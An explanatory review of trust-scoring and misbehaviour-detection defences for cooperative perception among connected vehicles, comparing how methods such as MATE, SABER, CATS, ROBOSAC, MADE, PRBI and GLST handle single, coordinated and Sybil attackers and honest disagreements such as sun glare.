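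**Fusion.** Finally, MATE uses the trust scores when it combines the reports. Tracking software normally predicts where an object should be, then moves the prediction part of the way towards each new report. A standard method called the Kalman filter calculates how far to move it, and MATE shortens that step for senders with low trust. Suppose a report is 2 metres from the prediction, and the filter would normally move the prediction half that distance, or 1 metre. If trust scales the step directly, a report from a sender with a trust of 0.2 moves it only 20 centimetres. This limits the influence of senders that shift real objects as well as those that invent objects.

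Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE with compromised senders. MATE accurately identified those senders, and trust-weighted fusion significantly reduced the error of the combined result. But in later tests by Liu and colleagues, where each attacker invented a single object and left its other reports unchanged, MATE missed most of the attackers.

### One lie among many true reports

A sender can do serious harm by lying about one object, even if it reports everything else truthfully. Liu and colleagues simulated this in CARLA with a car turning left across oncoming traffic. Something blocks the driver's view of an approaching vehicle, which is also continuously missing from the turning car's list of obstacles. The time to collision falls to zero and the two vehicles crash. The simulation was a single run meant to illustrate the danger, and it did not test whether a trust model would have prevented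 the crash.

One lie barely lowers a pooled trust score, which combines the evidence about all of a sender's objects. Suppose a sender reports on 21 objects for 30 frames. It is right about 20 of them every time and always wrong about the last one. It starts at Beta(1, 1), so after 600 correct reports and 30 false ones its trust is

(600 + 1) / (630 + 2) = 601/632 = 0.95

An honest sender whose detector makes 30 errors in 630 reports, a little under 5%, gets the same score as the sender who lies about one object. Liu and colleagues call this problem evidence dilution, and it also affects TruPercept's averaged sender trust.

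The two senders differ only in how their errors are spread across objects, so a heavier penalty, which applies equally to every error, does not distinguish them. All 30 of the malicious sender's errors concern one object, while the honest sender's could be scattered so that no object has more than two. The table compares the pooled scores under different penalties with each sender's lowest score for a single object.

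| Score | Malicious sender | Honest sender |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, each error counts once | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Pooled, each error counts 5 times | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pooled, each error counts 20 times | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lowest score for a single object | 1/32 = 0.03 | 29/32 = 0.91 |

Longer observation doesn't help either. After 300 frames the malicious sender has made 6,000 correct reports and 300 false ones, and its pooled trust is still 0.95. In busier traffic, with 40 correctly reported objects per frame instead of 20, its trust after 30 frames is even higher, at 0.97.

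Online marketplaces had the same weakness. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly by rating each other and partly through honest sales. One remedy in the Beta system is to give more weight to ratings for expensive transactions. IPEK's heavier penalties for lies about critical events follow the same idea, but they require the critical events to be identified in advance.

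Liu and colleagues tested heavier penalties in MATE, using late fusion and attackers that lied about one object. They multiplied the extra weight on negative evidence by two or four and changed nothing else.

| Extra weight on negative evidence | Omitted object: attackers flagged | Omitted object: honest senders flagged | Invented object: attackers flagged | Invented object: honest senders flagged |
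|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.2% | 14.5% | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| Doubled | 99.8% | 22.6% | 23.1% | 18.9% |
| Quadrupled | 99.8% | 31.0% | 35.6% | 32.0% |

For invented objects, the detection rate and the false alarm rate rise almost together. At the highest setting, MATE flags 36% of the attackers and 32% of the honest senders, which is only slightly better than picking senders at random.

Dilution alone can't explain why MATE misses invented objects. It should help a sender that hides one real object among many true reports just as much, yet MATE flags 97% of these attackers. The other cause is the weakness in the cyclist example. A sender loses less trust for contradicting a doubtful object than a well-supported one. A real object that one sender omits already has a history of support from the others, but an invented object has no history, and the attacker's own reports raise the trust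 in it.

### How SABER isolates a suspicious report

SABER keeps MATE as its first tier, so it still has a general score for each sender. A second tier examines suspicious pairs of one sender and one tracked object. The second tier never feeds back into the first.

Liu and colleagues found that most false or missing boxes from honest single vehicles were more than 50 metres away and short-lived. An attacker that wants to affect driving has to keep lying about something nearby. SABER's first step, screening, therefore considers only objects within a set distance of at least one vehicle and looks for errors that persist.

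It measures persistence with the cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 and that factories use to detect when a process starts to drift. Each pair has a running total that starts at 0. The total goes up when the sender makes a suspicious report and down when it doesn't, but never below 0. An omission counts as suspicious only if the sender declared that it could see the place. A reported box counts as suspicious while it matches none of the established objects.

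The size of the steps depends on two rates. The first, *p*₀, is how often honest senders produce such errors, and the second, *p*₁, is the higher rate that SABER should detect:

step up = log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

step down = log((1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₁))

Say honest senders miss a nearby object in 10% of frames and SABER should detect a rate of 50%. Each omission then adds 1.61 and each correct report subtracts 0.59. If the threshold is 8, five omissions in a row reach it. An honest car that misses an object twice gets to 3.22 and is back at 0 after six correct reports. A malicious sender that interrupts its omissions with one true report delays the screening by only two frames:

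| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | omitted | omitted | omitted | reported | omitted | omitted | omitted |
| Total | 1.61 | 3.22 | 4.83 | 4.24 | 5.85 | 7.46 | 9.07 |

SABER sets the actual threshold from recordings without attacks, so that only a chosen share of them would trigger screening. Reaching the threshold moves the pair to the second tier but does not yet flag the sender.

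**Step 2: a reference without the accused sender.** SABER estimates whether the object exists using only the other senders' reports. It also excludes the accused sender when calculating how reliable the others are, since a malicious sender could otherwise reduce the weight of senders that contradict it. The reference, *q*, starts at 0.5 and moves towards 1 if the others support the object or towards 0 if they contradict it.

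A sender that reports the object gets a consistency value of *q*, and a sender that omits it gets 1 − *q*. The weight of this evidence is

weight = λ × |2*q* − 1|

where λ is a multiplier of at least 1. If the other cars have driven *q* down to 0.1, reporting the object gives a consistency of only 0.1 and the evidence has 80% of its maximum weight. If nobody else has a view of the place, *q* stays at 0.5 and the weight is 0. The second tier therefore cannot penalise the oncoming car for being the only one to report the pedestrian behind the truck. For the same reason, it cannot penalise a sender that invents a pedestrian there.

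**Step 3** gives each selected pair its own trust score, a Beta distribution, so true reports about other objects can't make up for the suspicious one. The score starts from the sender's general trust. When a pair enters the second tier, SABER also adds the stored recent contradictions that led to its selection.

An example shows the effect of that memory. The sender starts with a general trust of 0.95, weighted as ten observations, so the pair's α and β start at 9.5 and 0.5. It repeatedly reports a false object for which the reference stays at 0.1. With a λ of 10 and a penalty of 3 for contradictions, each report adds 0.6 to α and 16.2 to β. Screening triggers in the fifth frame, as above, and SABER flags a sender whose trust is below 0.1. The calculation ignores forgetting.

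| Frame | Pair trust with memory | Pair trust without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | not yet assessed | not yet assessed |
| 5 | 0.133 | 0.377 |
| 8 | 0.099 | 0.154 |
| 12 | 0.079 | 0.099 |

With memory, SABER flags the sender in the eighth frame. Without it, the same sender would stay unflagged until the twelfth.

Forgetting old evidence limits how far a pair's trust can fall. If a tenth of the past evidence is removed in each frame, an endless series of lies counts for no more than ten new ones. Liu and colleagues point out that persistent lying therefore doesn't guarantee detection. The other senders' evidence also has to be strong enough.

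In step 4, the sender's final trust is the lower of its general score and its lowest pair score. One strongly contradicted object is enough to lower it, whatever the sender reports about other objects. Lying about several objects does not lower it further if the contradictions are equally strong. A pair leaves the second tier once the sender's reports about that object have again agreed with the others for long enough.

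This cap makes SABER sensitive to persistent honest mistakes, such as when a detector repeatedly mistakes the same pole for a person. The spatial limit and the screening are meant to keep such cases rare.

### Results in late fusion

Liu and colleagues compared SABER with MATE on the simulated dataset OPV2V. Each scene has three to five connected vehicles, one of them malicious. The attacker omits objects in 341 cases and invents them in 347. In the main test, all vehicles are honest for ten frames, then the attacker lies for ten.

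The table shows the results for lies about one object. The detection threshold is 0.1 for SABER and 0.8 for MATE.

| | MATE, omitted | SABER, omitted | MATE, invented | SABER, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest senders flagged before the attack | 22.8% | 1.5% | 22.3% | 0.6% |
| Attackers flagged at the end | 97.2% | 90.3% | 11.4% | 100% |
| Honest senders flagged at the end | 14.5% | 3.5% | 10.1% | 5.6% |
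| ROC-AUC | 0.939 | 0.984 | 0.531 | 0.958 |

ROC-AUC improves most for invented objects, rising by 0.427 from MATE's 0.531, which is barely above random guessing. For omitted objects, MATE already separates the senders well, and at these thresholds it flags more of the attackers than SABER. But it also flags four times as many honest senders, and before the attack begins it flags more than one in five.

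The results depend strongly on how long the lie lasts:

| Length of attack | 5 frames | 7 frames | 10 frames | 20 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted object: attackers flagged | 75.3% | 88.7% | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| Omitted object: honest senders flagged | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Invented object: attackers flagged | 1.2% | 26.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Invented object: honest senders flagged | 0.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 7.5% |

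SABER flags only 1.2% of senders that have invented an object for five frames, or half a second at ten frames per second. By then, a receiver may already have braked for the object. ROC-AUC for these attacks is still 0.948, because the attackers' scores are already lower than most honest senders' scores, even though they have not yet fallen below the fixed threshold. A vehicle on the road would rely on that threshold, so the 1.2% is the detection rate it would get.

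### Which parts of SABER matter

Liu and colleagues removed the components one at a time to find out which ones produce the improvement. The table gives the share of attackers that each version flags after ten frames, at the same threshold of 0.1.

| Version | Omitted object | Invented object |
|---|---|---|
| Full SABER | 90.3% | 100% |
| One pooled score in the second tier | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| Accused sender included in the reference | 5.5% | 0% |
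| No extra weight on the selected evidence (λ) | 11.4% | 0% |

Keeping a separate score for each object is the paper's central idea, but at this threshold removing it weakens the method less than the other changes do. This is presumably in part because the screening stays in place, so the pooled score includes only evidence about suspicious objects and not the hundred true reports about other objects. The method almost stops working when a suspected sender's own detection counts as evidence that the object is real.

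The zeros exaggerate the difference, because a version can rank senders sensibly and still produce scores that never fall below 0.1. For a fairer comparison, Liu and colleagues gave each version its own threshold and required it to flag at least 90% of attackers in both kinds of attack. All three reduced versions met that requirement, but each flagged more honest senders than the full method. In a separate test, removing the memory slowed the fall in the attacker's trust but did not change when screening was triggered.

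### Altered feature maps

SABER also works with intermediate fusion, where it checks the boxes that the receiver obtains from each sender's feature map. Liu and colleagues could therefore compare it with two defences designed for feature maps, ROBOSAC and LUCIA. ROBOSAC accepts a group of senders if the combined detections agree well enough with the receiver's own. LUCIA scores each sender by how much its features disagree with the other senders' features.

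The comparison uses attacks from earlier research. "Data fabrication" changes the features around one object, while SOMBRA changes the whole map. For attacks on one object, each cell gives the share of attackers flagged, then the share of honest senders flagged after the slash.

| Attack | SABER | MATE | LUCIA | ROBOSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data fabrication, invented object | 87.6% / 1.4% | 34.3% / 20.7% | 27.1% / 27.4% | 1.9% / 1.9% |
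| Data fabrication, omitted object | 85.9% / 1.3% | 94.7% / 26.0% | 30.0% / 27.7% | 3.9% / 3.5% |
| SOMBRA, omitted object | 85.9% / 1.6% | 97.1% / 26.7% | 90.9% / 3.3% | 4.8% / 3.7% |

With both ROBOSAC and LUCIA, agreement elsewhere in the scene can hide a lie about one object. ROBOSAC measures agreement over the whole set of detections, so one wrong box among many correct ones still passes. LUCIA averages disagreement over the map, so it detects SOMBRA's widespread changes much more easily than a change around one object. Against SOMBRA, LUCIA separates attackers from honest senders better than SABER does, with a ROC-AUC of 0.993 compared with 0.965.

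SABER flagged only about half of the attackers that used a third, weaker method, but many of those attacks had failed anyway. At the end of the test, this method had removed the target in 64% of the cases checked and created a false object in only 32%.

### Lies that SABER cannot catch

The tests favoured SABER, which relies on witnesses, because every invented object was within 40 metres of the attacker and at a location that at least two honest vehicles could see throughout the attack. The 100% detection rate therefore doesn't extend to objects that other vehicles couldn't check, such as a false pedestrian behind a truck, where the reference would stay at 0.5.

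If only one honest vehicle can see the location, its report conflicts with the lying sender's, and nothing shows which is right. Leaving the sender being checked out of the reference doesn't help, because each sender can then be checked only against the other. A better trust history for one of them might settle the conflict, but the tests erased all trust histories after every 30-frame window, so they don't measure how much a long history would help.

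An attacker can also lie briefly about many different objects instead of repeatedly about one. SABER keeps evidence about each object separate, which prevents dilution but also means that these brief lies never add up in the second tier. Liu and colleagues give no guarantee against attacks that last one or two frames or keep changing targets. MATE's pooled score, which SABER still uses in the first tier, may catch some of them.

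SABER's threat model assumes a single malicious sender. Several malicious senders that support one another's false objects could corrupt the reference. The model also assumes that the computer combining the reports is trustworthy. This is natural when the ego vehicle does its own fusion, but it is a much stronger assumption when a roadside unit does it for every vehicle at a junction.

The last exclusion lets a malicious sender easily hide an object by declaring its location out of view. SABER counts an omission only if the sender has declared the place visible, and it accepts these declarations without checking them. The experiments did not test this attack, because the attacker always declared that it could see the object it left out.

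Liu and colleagues leave this behaviour out because it withholds information rather than supplying a false observation. For the car turning left, the distinction matters only if its planning software treats an unobserved lane differently from an empty one. A cautious planner would wait or edge forward until it could see the lane. A planner that treats every place without a reported object as free would turn into the oncoming vehicle in both cases, and the sender's trust score would not change.

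## Senders who coordinate, and defences that rely on an honest majority

SABER assumes that only one sender is malicious. If two senders report the same nonexistent pedestrian, their reports support each other, and an honest car that contradicts them may appear to be the malicious sender.

### Independent errors and coordinated lies

A majority vote works well when errors are independent. Suppose three vehicles can see a disputed place, and each has a 10% chance of being malicious regardless of the other two. Malicious vehicles hold the majority if two or all three of the witnesses are malicious:

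3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

The probability of a false majority is therefore 2.8%, compared with 10% for relying on one vehicle. It falls to 0.9% with five witnesses and 0.3% with seven.

Honest mistakes usually pose even less risk, because the wrong reports also have to agree with each other. Two cars that each detect a nonexistent pedestrian in a different place do not form a majority for either pedestrian. However, honest errors are not always independent, since two cars with the same detector may mistake the same pole for a person.

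Coordinated senders agree on what to report and are likely to be near each other. In the extreme case, the witnesses are either all malicious or all honest. If 10% of vehicles are malicious, a false majority then occurs 10% of the time, however many witnesses there are. An attacker with several cars can cause false majorities more often by choosing a place where those cars outnumber the honest ones.

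*CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses the independent calculation to estimate how often a majority would mislead a vehicle. It puts the chance that a trusted vehicle is sending false data at any given moment at 3.6 in ten million. This figure is based on sensor and software failure rates and excludes malice for lack of data. For LiDAR, for example, the paper assumes that 10% of units fail within ten years and that other vehicles keep trusting a faulty one for 250 seconds. With three witnesses, the probability of a false majority is then less than one in a trillion.

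To allow for many colluding attackers, Asavisanu and colleagues also raise the chance of false data to 1%. The average risk of a wrong decision stays below seven in a million. But the formula treats every vehicle as independent, so the 1% figure describes many separate attackers rather than a group acting together.

### Counting the witnesses

A defence that relies on an honest majority needs that majority among the vehicles that can see the disputed place. If ten connected cars are around the parked truck and two are malicious, honest cars outnumber malicious ones by four to one. But if only the two malicious cars and one honest car can see behind the truck, the malicious cars outvote the honest one by two to one. The other seven cars, including the ego vehicle, have no evidence either way.

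The overall share of malicious vehicles is therefore a poor predictor of a vote's outcome. In TruPercept's test, 10% of all vehicles were malicious, which lowered its AP for easy cars by 11 points, but the malicious share of the vehicles voting on any one false car could have been anything from none to all.

Coordination also affects trust scores. When a malicious car invents a pedestrian that no other car can check, TruPercept has no evaluations to average. If a second malicious car claims a perfect view and confirms the pedestrian with a score of 1, trust in the detection becomes 1. This false confirmation also raises the first car's trust score. An honest witness with a full view would lower trust in the detection to 0.5, but a third malicious car confirming it in the same way would raise it to 0.67.

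### One attacker posing as several vehicles

An attacker may not need several cars, because in a Sybil attack one device poses as many senders, for example by using several of its pseudonyms at once.

Asavisanu and colleagues' CATS system gives each vehicle one permanent identity in tamper-proof hardware and a pool of pseudonym certificates valid for at most 24 hours. Vehicles vote on each other's reliability, and a central authority links each pseudonym to the vehicle's permanent identity, so each vehicle has one vote regardless of how many pseudonyms it holds.

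This protects the votes but not the comparison of bounding boxes on the road, where the receiver knows the senders only by their pseudonyms. Tamper-proof hardware stops an attacker from copying the keys, but not necessarily from using them in a car the attacker controls. If that car signed messages under three of its pseudonyms at once, the receiver could count it as three separate cars. The receiver could check for a car at each sender's claimed position, but only where its own sensors can see.

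### Combining votes with reputations

Asavisanu and colleagues combine reputation systems with majority voting because reputation systems respond slowly when a trusted vehicle starts sending false data, and a majority vote needs enough witnesses.

In CATS, the receiving vehicle compares a sender's data with its own detections. It votes for the sender if the two agree, votes against it if they conflict, and doesn't vote if it can't see the area in question. The votes go to the authority over the internet. When a vehicle's reputation drops below a threshold, other vehicles keep checking its reports but stop using them. A vehicle also receives a warning when another votes against it, and is banned if this happens again in a later 20-second window.

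The authority writes each vehicle's trust status into its certificates, so a receiver knows the status of a sender it has never met. But the authority must be able to link pseudonyms to vehicles, and ETSI designed its misbehaviour reports to prevent this linking.

The receiver also compares trusted senders' reports with one another and rejects those in the minority. This check needs at least three vehicles with a view of the same object. With fewer, the receiver relies on reputation alone. Asavisanu and colleagues recommend accepting data even from a single trusted sender, because a vehicle can then use shared data 99.99% of the time, up from 95%.

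Asavisanu and colleagues simulated rush-hour traffic in Berlin and Boston, with an average of more than 27,000 vehicles on the road, up to 20% of them faulty or malicious. CATS let through 230 times fewer bad messages on average than the next best system, which used only reputations, but it blocked about four times as many good ones. They also tested a system modelled on TruPercept, which they criticise for losing its record of past misbehaviour within a few minutes.

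Both halves of CATS helped block bad messages. Without the majority check, up to 2.6 times as many got through. Without reputations, the share that got through rose from less than 0.003% to almost 0.4%.

On average, CATS banned a misbehaving vehicle in less than 58 seconds, which is fast for a reputation system, but half of the contacts in the Bologna traffic simulation lasted less than 25 seconds. The ban would therefore mostly protect the vehicles that the attacker meets next. During the current encounter, the receiver depends on the majority check and on the attacker being marked as untrusted, which happens sooner than a ban.

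CATS limits how often a vehicle can vote for or against the same vehicle, and how many vehicles it can vote against in a given period. These limits make it harder for a group to raise its members' reputations or ruin those of others, but they do not stop the members from all reporting the same false object. In the traffic simulations, malicious vehicles switched between good and bad data but did not deliberately support one another's false reports, so the results don't show how well the majority check handles coordinated reports.

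### Using the ego vehicle's own perception

A defence can avoid counting votes by comparing the reports with something the other senders do not control, most obviously the ego vehicle's own detections. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) does this for shared feature maps with a method called ROBOSAC. It first runs the detector on the ego vehicle's own features, then adds the features of a randomly chosen group of senders and runs it again. If the two sets of boxes are similar enough, the ego vehicle accepts the group. Otherwise it draws another group, and after a set number of failures it uses only its own detections.

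The number of draws depends on the share of malicious senders, η, the desired group size, *s*, and the desired probability of finding an honest group, *p*:

draws = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − (1 − η)^*s*)

For example, if 20% of senders are malicious, a random group of three is entirely honest with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. Finding an honest group with 99% probability takes 7 draws (6.4, rounded up).

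This formula also wrongly assumes independence, because it treats the members of a group as separate random draws from a large population. With two malicious senders out of five, it gives 19 draws for a 99% chance of finding an honest group of three. But only one of the ten possible groups of three is honest, so 19 draws find it with a probability of 86%, the same figure that Li and colleagues measured.

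With one malicious sender out of five and no defence, AP at an IoU of 0.5 was 39.7%, below the 63.5% that the ego vehicle reached alone. ROBOSAC reached 77.3% with up to seven draws, close to the 78.0% that three honest senders would give. It doesn't need an honest majority. When four of the five senders were malicious, it found the honest one after 4.7 draws on average.

*MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) also uses the ego vehicle as the reference but inspects each sender separately. It runs the detector with and without the sender's features and applies two tests. The first measures whether the ego vehicle's own detections lose confidence or move when those features are added. The second measures whether the change in the feature map resembles the changes honest senders cause. MADE flags the sender if either result would occur in at most 2.5% of honest cases, or if each would occur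 in at most 5%.

In tests with one malicious sender, MADE flagged 59% of the weakest attacks and about 95% of the stronger ones. It also flagged 5.5% to 7.6% of honest senders.

Zhao and colleagues then compared independent attackers with coordinated ones. Few papers in this literature make that comparison. Each test scene has an ego vehicle and three senders. The table gives AP in percent at an IoU of 0.5. The perfect defence removes every malicious sender and keeps every honest one.

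| | 2 independent | 2 coordinated | 3 independent | 3 coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21.6 | 20.2 | 15.8 | 14.4 |
| MADE | 56.0 | 53.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Perfect defence | 57.4 | 57.4 | 49.6 | 49.6 |

With two attackers, coordination more than doubled the gap between MADE and a perfect defence, and with three it increased the gap from 1 point to almost 6. Because MADE inspects senders one at a time, it can miss a group whose members each do little damage alone. The losses are still modest given that two malicious senders out of three are already a majority.

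With three malicious senders, no honest sender is left, so the perfect defence leaves the ego vehicle with only its own detections, which score 49.6%. MADE scores 44.0%, so the messages it failed to remove made the result worse than not sharing at all.

Neither defence can resolve a disagreement about what is behind the truck, because a real pedestrian and an invented one both appear only when the ego vehicle adds the sender's features. ROBOSAC has to allow some new objects, or it would reject every group that contributes anything useful. MADE's first test depends mainly on objects that the ego vehicle had already detected, so a new one has little effect on it. The feature-map test may still detect something unusual, but it has no independent data about that area.

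### Using the previous frame

The ego vehicle's own perception is a poor reference if someone has deceived its sensors. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore also treat the ego vehicle as a possible source of false data. Their defence, PRBI (Pseudo-Random Bayesian Inference), compares the fused detections with those from the previous frame.

Li and colleagues had already tried this in 2023 to save computation. ROBOSAC's speed rose from 14.2 to 19.2 frames per second, and its AP fell from 77.5% to 75.8%. PRBI goes further by using the comparisons to work out how many vehicles are malicious and which ones.

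PRBI measures how similar two successive frames are:

similarity = matched boxes / (boxes now + boxes before − matched boxes)

In Yu and colleagues' tests, the similarity averaged about 0.8 without an attack and rarely exceeded 0.3 during one. PRBI raises an alarm when the similarity falls below 0.35. It then divides the vehicles into two groups, runs the detector on each group's features and compares each result with the previous accepted frame. It gives every vehicle in a group a normal mark if the group's result is similar enough, and an abnormal mark otherwise.

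**Estimating the number of attackers.** Suppose PRBI assigned each vehicle to a test group by tossing a coin. The group would leave out one particular malicious vehicle half of the time, two of them a quarter of the time, and *k* of them (1/2)^*k* of the time. Only groups that leave out all malicious vehicles should pass. If η now stands for the share of marks that are normal, the estimated number of malicious vehicles is

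*k* = log₂(1/η)

For example, five vehicles receive 60 marks over 12 frames. If 15 of the marks are normal, η is 0.25 and *k* is log₂ 4 = 2. Those 15 marks could come from the three honest vehicles passing together in five of the frames.

The grouping is only "pseudo-random" because PRBI uses its current estimate of the number of attackers to choose the groups. If it estimates two attackers, it puts the two most suspicious vehicles in one group and the rest in the other. If the estimate is too low, at least one malicious vehicle remains among the rest and both groups fail, which lowers the share of normal marks and raises the estimate. Once the estimate is high enough, the rest pass and the estimate falls again. It settles around the true number, and the vehicles that have never received a normal mark are the suspects.

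With five vehicles, PRBI needed an average of 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. PRBI normally needs two checks, but it needs more if both groups fail when an attack begins. It identified every malicious vehicle, even when four of the five were malicious. With two malicious vehicles, it also wrongly flagged between 4% and 11% of the honest ones, depending on the settings.

PRBI takes longer to reach a stable estimate as the number of vehicles grows, although the number of checks per frame does not increase. It needed about four frames with five vehicles, around 100 with 15 and up to 500 with 20. At the dataset's five frames per second, 100 frames take 20 seconds and 500 take 100 seconds, by which time many of the vehicles would have driven away. PRBI can leave out suspicious vehicles while the estimate is settling, so the receiver still has some protection.

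In one set of tests, Yu and colleagues made two of the five vehicles malicious and used three attacks. The table gives AP in percent at an IoU of 0.5.

| | AP |
|---|---|
| Shared, no attack | 80.7 |
| One vehicle alone | 56.4 |
| Shared, under attack, no defence | 10.7 to 17.0 |
| Shared, under attack, with PRBI | 68.8 to 71.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, PRBI restored precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its pre-attack level. The detailed results show that these percentages are actually the share of the lost AP that PRBI recovered, averaged over IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. In the results table, AP reached 85% to 89% of its pre-attack level. Detection was still clearly better when vehicles shared data with PRBI than when one vehicle worked alone.

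### One missing box out of twenty

The attacks in those tests disrupted most of the scene, which is why the similarity between frames fell so far. A lie about one object barely changes it. Suppose the previous frame had 20 boxes, and malicious senders remove one of them while everything else stays the same. The similarity is

19 / (19 + 20 − 19) = 0.95

A similarity of 0.95 is higher than the average of about 0.8 in frames without an attack, because ordinary traffic and detector errors change more than one box in twenty. Adding one false box also gives 0.95. If nothing else changed, 14 of the 20 boxes would have to disappear before the similarity fell below the alarm threshold of 0.35.

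Yu and colleagues accept such misses because, they argue, an attack that leaves the similarity high has not greatly affected perception and does no irreversible harm. This is true of most boxes, but not if the missing box is an oncoming car. The similarity measure, like AP, gives a box the same weight wherever it lies.

False data that is accepted once also becomes part of the next reference. If an accepted frame omits an object, the next frame can omit it too without reducing similarity. PRBI also assumes that the first frame is correct, so a car that arrives at a junction where coordinated senders are already reporting a false object would start with that object in its reference.

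ROBOSAC also judges the scene as a whole, so it can miss a false report about one object, as Liu and colleagues note in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning*. Moving an object slightly is even harder to detect than removing it. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, tested shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres with each defence set to a 5% false alarm rate. ROBOSAC and MATE detected at most 5% of the cases and MADE detected 7% to 9%, so they did little or no better than flagging senders at random.

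Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that future attackers might find changes that were both dangerous and too subtle for ROBOSAC to detect, although they knew of none at the time.

### False consensus in feature maps

Defences that compare senders with one another are the most vulnerable to coordinated attacks. With LUCIA, for example, several malicious senders raise one another's trust by transmitting similar feature maps. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a pseudo-consensus.

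GLST (Global-Local Structural Trust) adds two comparisons to the one that LUCIA uses, and the ego vehicle then gives each sender's features a weight based on the combined score:

- The global comparison measures how far a sender's whole feature map is from everyone else's. It contributes 30% of the score.
- The local comparison contributes 50% and covers only areas where the ego vehicle's features are strong but its detector is uncertain. It compares the sender with a trust-weighted average of all vehicles, or with the ego vehicle alone if there are no more than three vehicles.
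- The structural comparison contributes the remaining 20%. It measures whether the pattern of features in those same areas resembles the ego vehicle's.

He and colleagues tested GLST on OPV2V with an attack that keeps the malicious features similar to honest ones. Without an attack, AP at an IoU of 0.5 was 91%. The table gives AP under attack, in percent.

| Malicious senders | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
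| No defence | 37 | 22 | 17 | 9 |
| LUCIA | 85 | 25 | 13 | 11 |
| ROBOSAC | 49 | 75 | 66 | 50 |
| GLST | 82 | 79 | 67 | 67 |

LUCIA was the best defence against one malicious sender but almost useless against two, because its trust scores for honest and malicious vehicles were then too close to separate them. With two attackers, honest vehicles scored 0.68 on average and malicious ones 0.62. GLST gave honest vehicles an average of 0.32 and malicious ones 0.02.

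GLST's result with four attackers is impressive because no OPV2V scene has more than seven vehicles, so the attackers always outnumber the honest vehicles, even counting the ego vehicle. But the comparison has no baseline for the ego vehicle working alone. In the CoDynTrust tests on part of the same dataset, one vehicle alone reached 64.3%. The set-ups differ, but GLST's 67% with four attackers may be little better than not sharing at all. ROBOSAC's AP oddly rises from 49% to 75% when a second attacker joins, and He and colleagues do not explain why.

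The attackers in these tests each altered their own features separately, with the same goal and method but without coordinating. That was apparently enough to make LUCIA's scores for them overlap with those of honest vehicles. Senders that deliberately matched their false reports could form a stronger consensus, and He and colleagues did not test GLST against such senders.

GLST also depends on an honest ego vehicle with a useful view. Its local and structural comparisons cover only areas where the ego vehicle has strong features, which probably excludes the area behind the truck because no laser points reach it. For a pedestrian reported there, only the global comparison remains, and several senders reporting similar false data can mislead it.

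## When an honest vehicle is judged dishonest

A defence that compares senders has to decide which one to blame when their reports conflict. Most of the defences so far rely on the following inference:

1. This sender's report disagrees with the other senders' reports.
2. Honest senders agree about what they can see.
3. So this sender is faulty or lying.

A vehicle that disagrees with the others may still be honest, because two honest vehicles can have different evidence about the same place. Even if honest vehicles always agreed, a conflict would prove only that at least one vehicle was faulty or lying. Blaming the odd one out would also require an honest majority, which coordinated senders can prevent.

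### Honest reasons to disagree

Visibility is a matter of degree. Suppose the pedestrian behind the parked truck leans out. The oncoming car gets 40 laser points from the pedestrian, and the ego vehicle gets 3 from one shoulder. Both have a line of sight, but probably only the oncoming car's detector will output a box. A defence that treats visibility as yes or no counts the ego vehicle's missing box as contradicting the oncoming car's detection. TruPercept's graded visibility would give the missing box a weight of only 3/40 (0.075).

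Detectors also differ in how often they miss cars. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning*, Liu and colleagues measured how often an honest vehicle missed an ordinary car less than 40 metres away. On simulated data, the detector PIXOR missed 20% of these cars and PointPillars missed 9%. On V2X-Real, a dataset of real recordings, PointPillars missed 33%. If one vehicle used PIXOR and another used PointPillars, and their errors were independent, they would disagree on about one in four of these cars in the simulated data.

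Fog and heavy rain reduce LiDAR range for every vehicle in the area. Low sun blinds only the cameras that face it, so it can make a single honest vehicle disagree with all the others.

### Facing the sun

*A Context-Aware Grid-Based Trust Management Model applied to Collective Perception* (Ecker, 2023) simulates low sun at a T-junction in CARLA. A connected car and a roadside unit observe the junction with cameras while a car without a radio approaches. At first, a building hides the approaching car from the connected car, so only the roadside unit can see it. A central server divides the area into cells 20 centimetres wide and combines the connected car's and roadside unit's estimates of which cells are occupied.

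With the sun shining into its camera, the roadside unit failed to detect the connected car and reported an object on the roof of a building. Its detections still had high confidence. Ecker's model corrects for this by multiplying the detector's confidence by a sun factor, which it estimates from the angle between the sun and the camera's direction. For example, a confidence of 0.8 and a sun factor of 0.3 give 0.24. The model counts a cell as free if the result is below 0.5.

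The table gives F2 scores in percent. The F2 score combines precision and recall, with more weight on recall.

| | Car alone | Roadside unit alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No glare | 77.3 | 85.3 | 93.6 |
| Glare, no correction | 77.4 | 48.7 | 67.2 |
| Glare, with correction | 77.4 | 46.6 | 69.0 |

The correction raised the combined score by 1.8 points, but the car alone still scored 8.4 points higher. One likely reason is that the model treats a doubtful detection as evidence that the cell is free, even though a blinded camera provides little evidence either way.

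The same rule lowers trust in the roadside unit, because the server now finds that the unit contradicts the car. Ecker intends this result, since the model uses trust to describe measurement quality. However, the loss of trust also lowers the sender's reputation, which falls faster than it rises. A model that identified the sun as the cause could give the current report less weight without changing that reputation.

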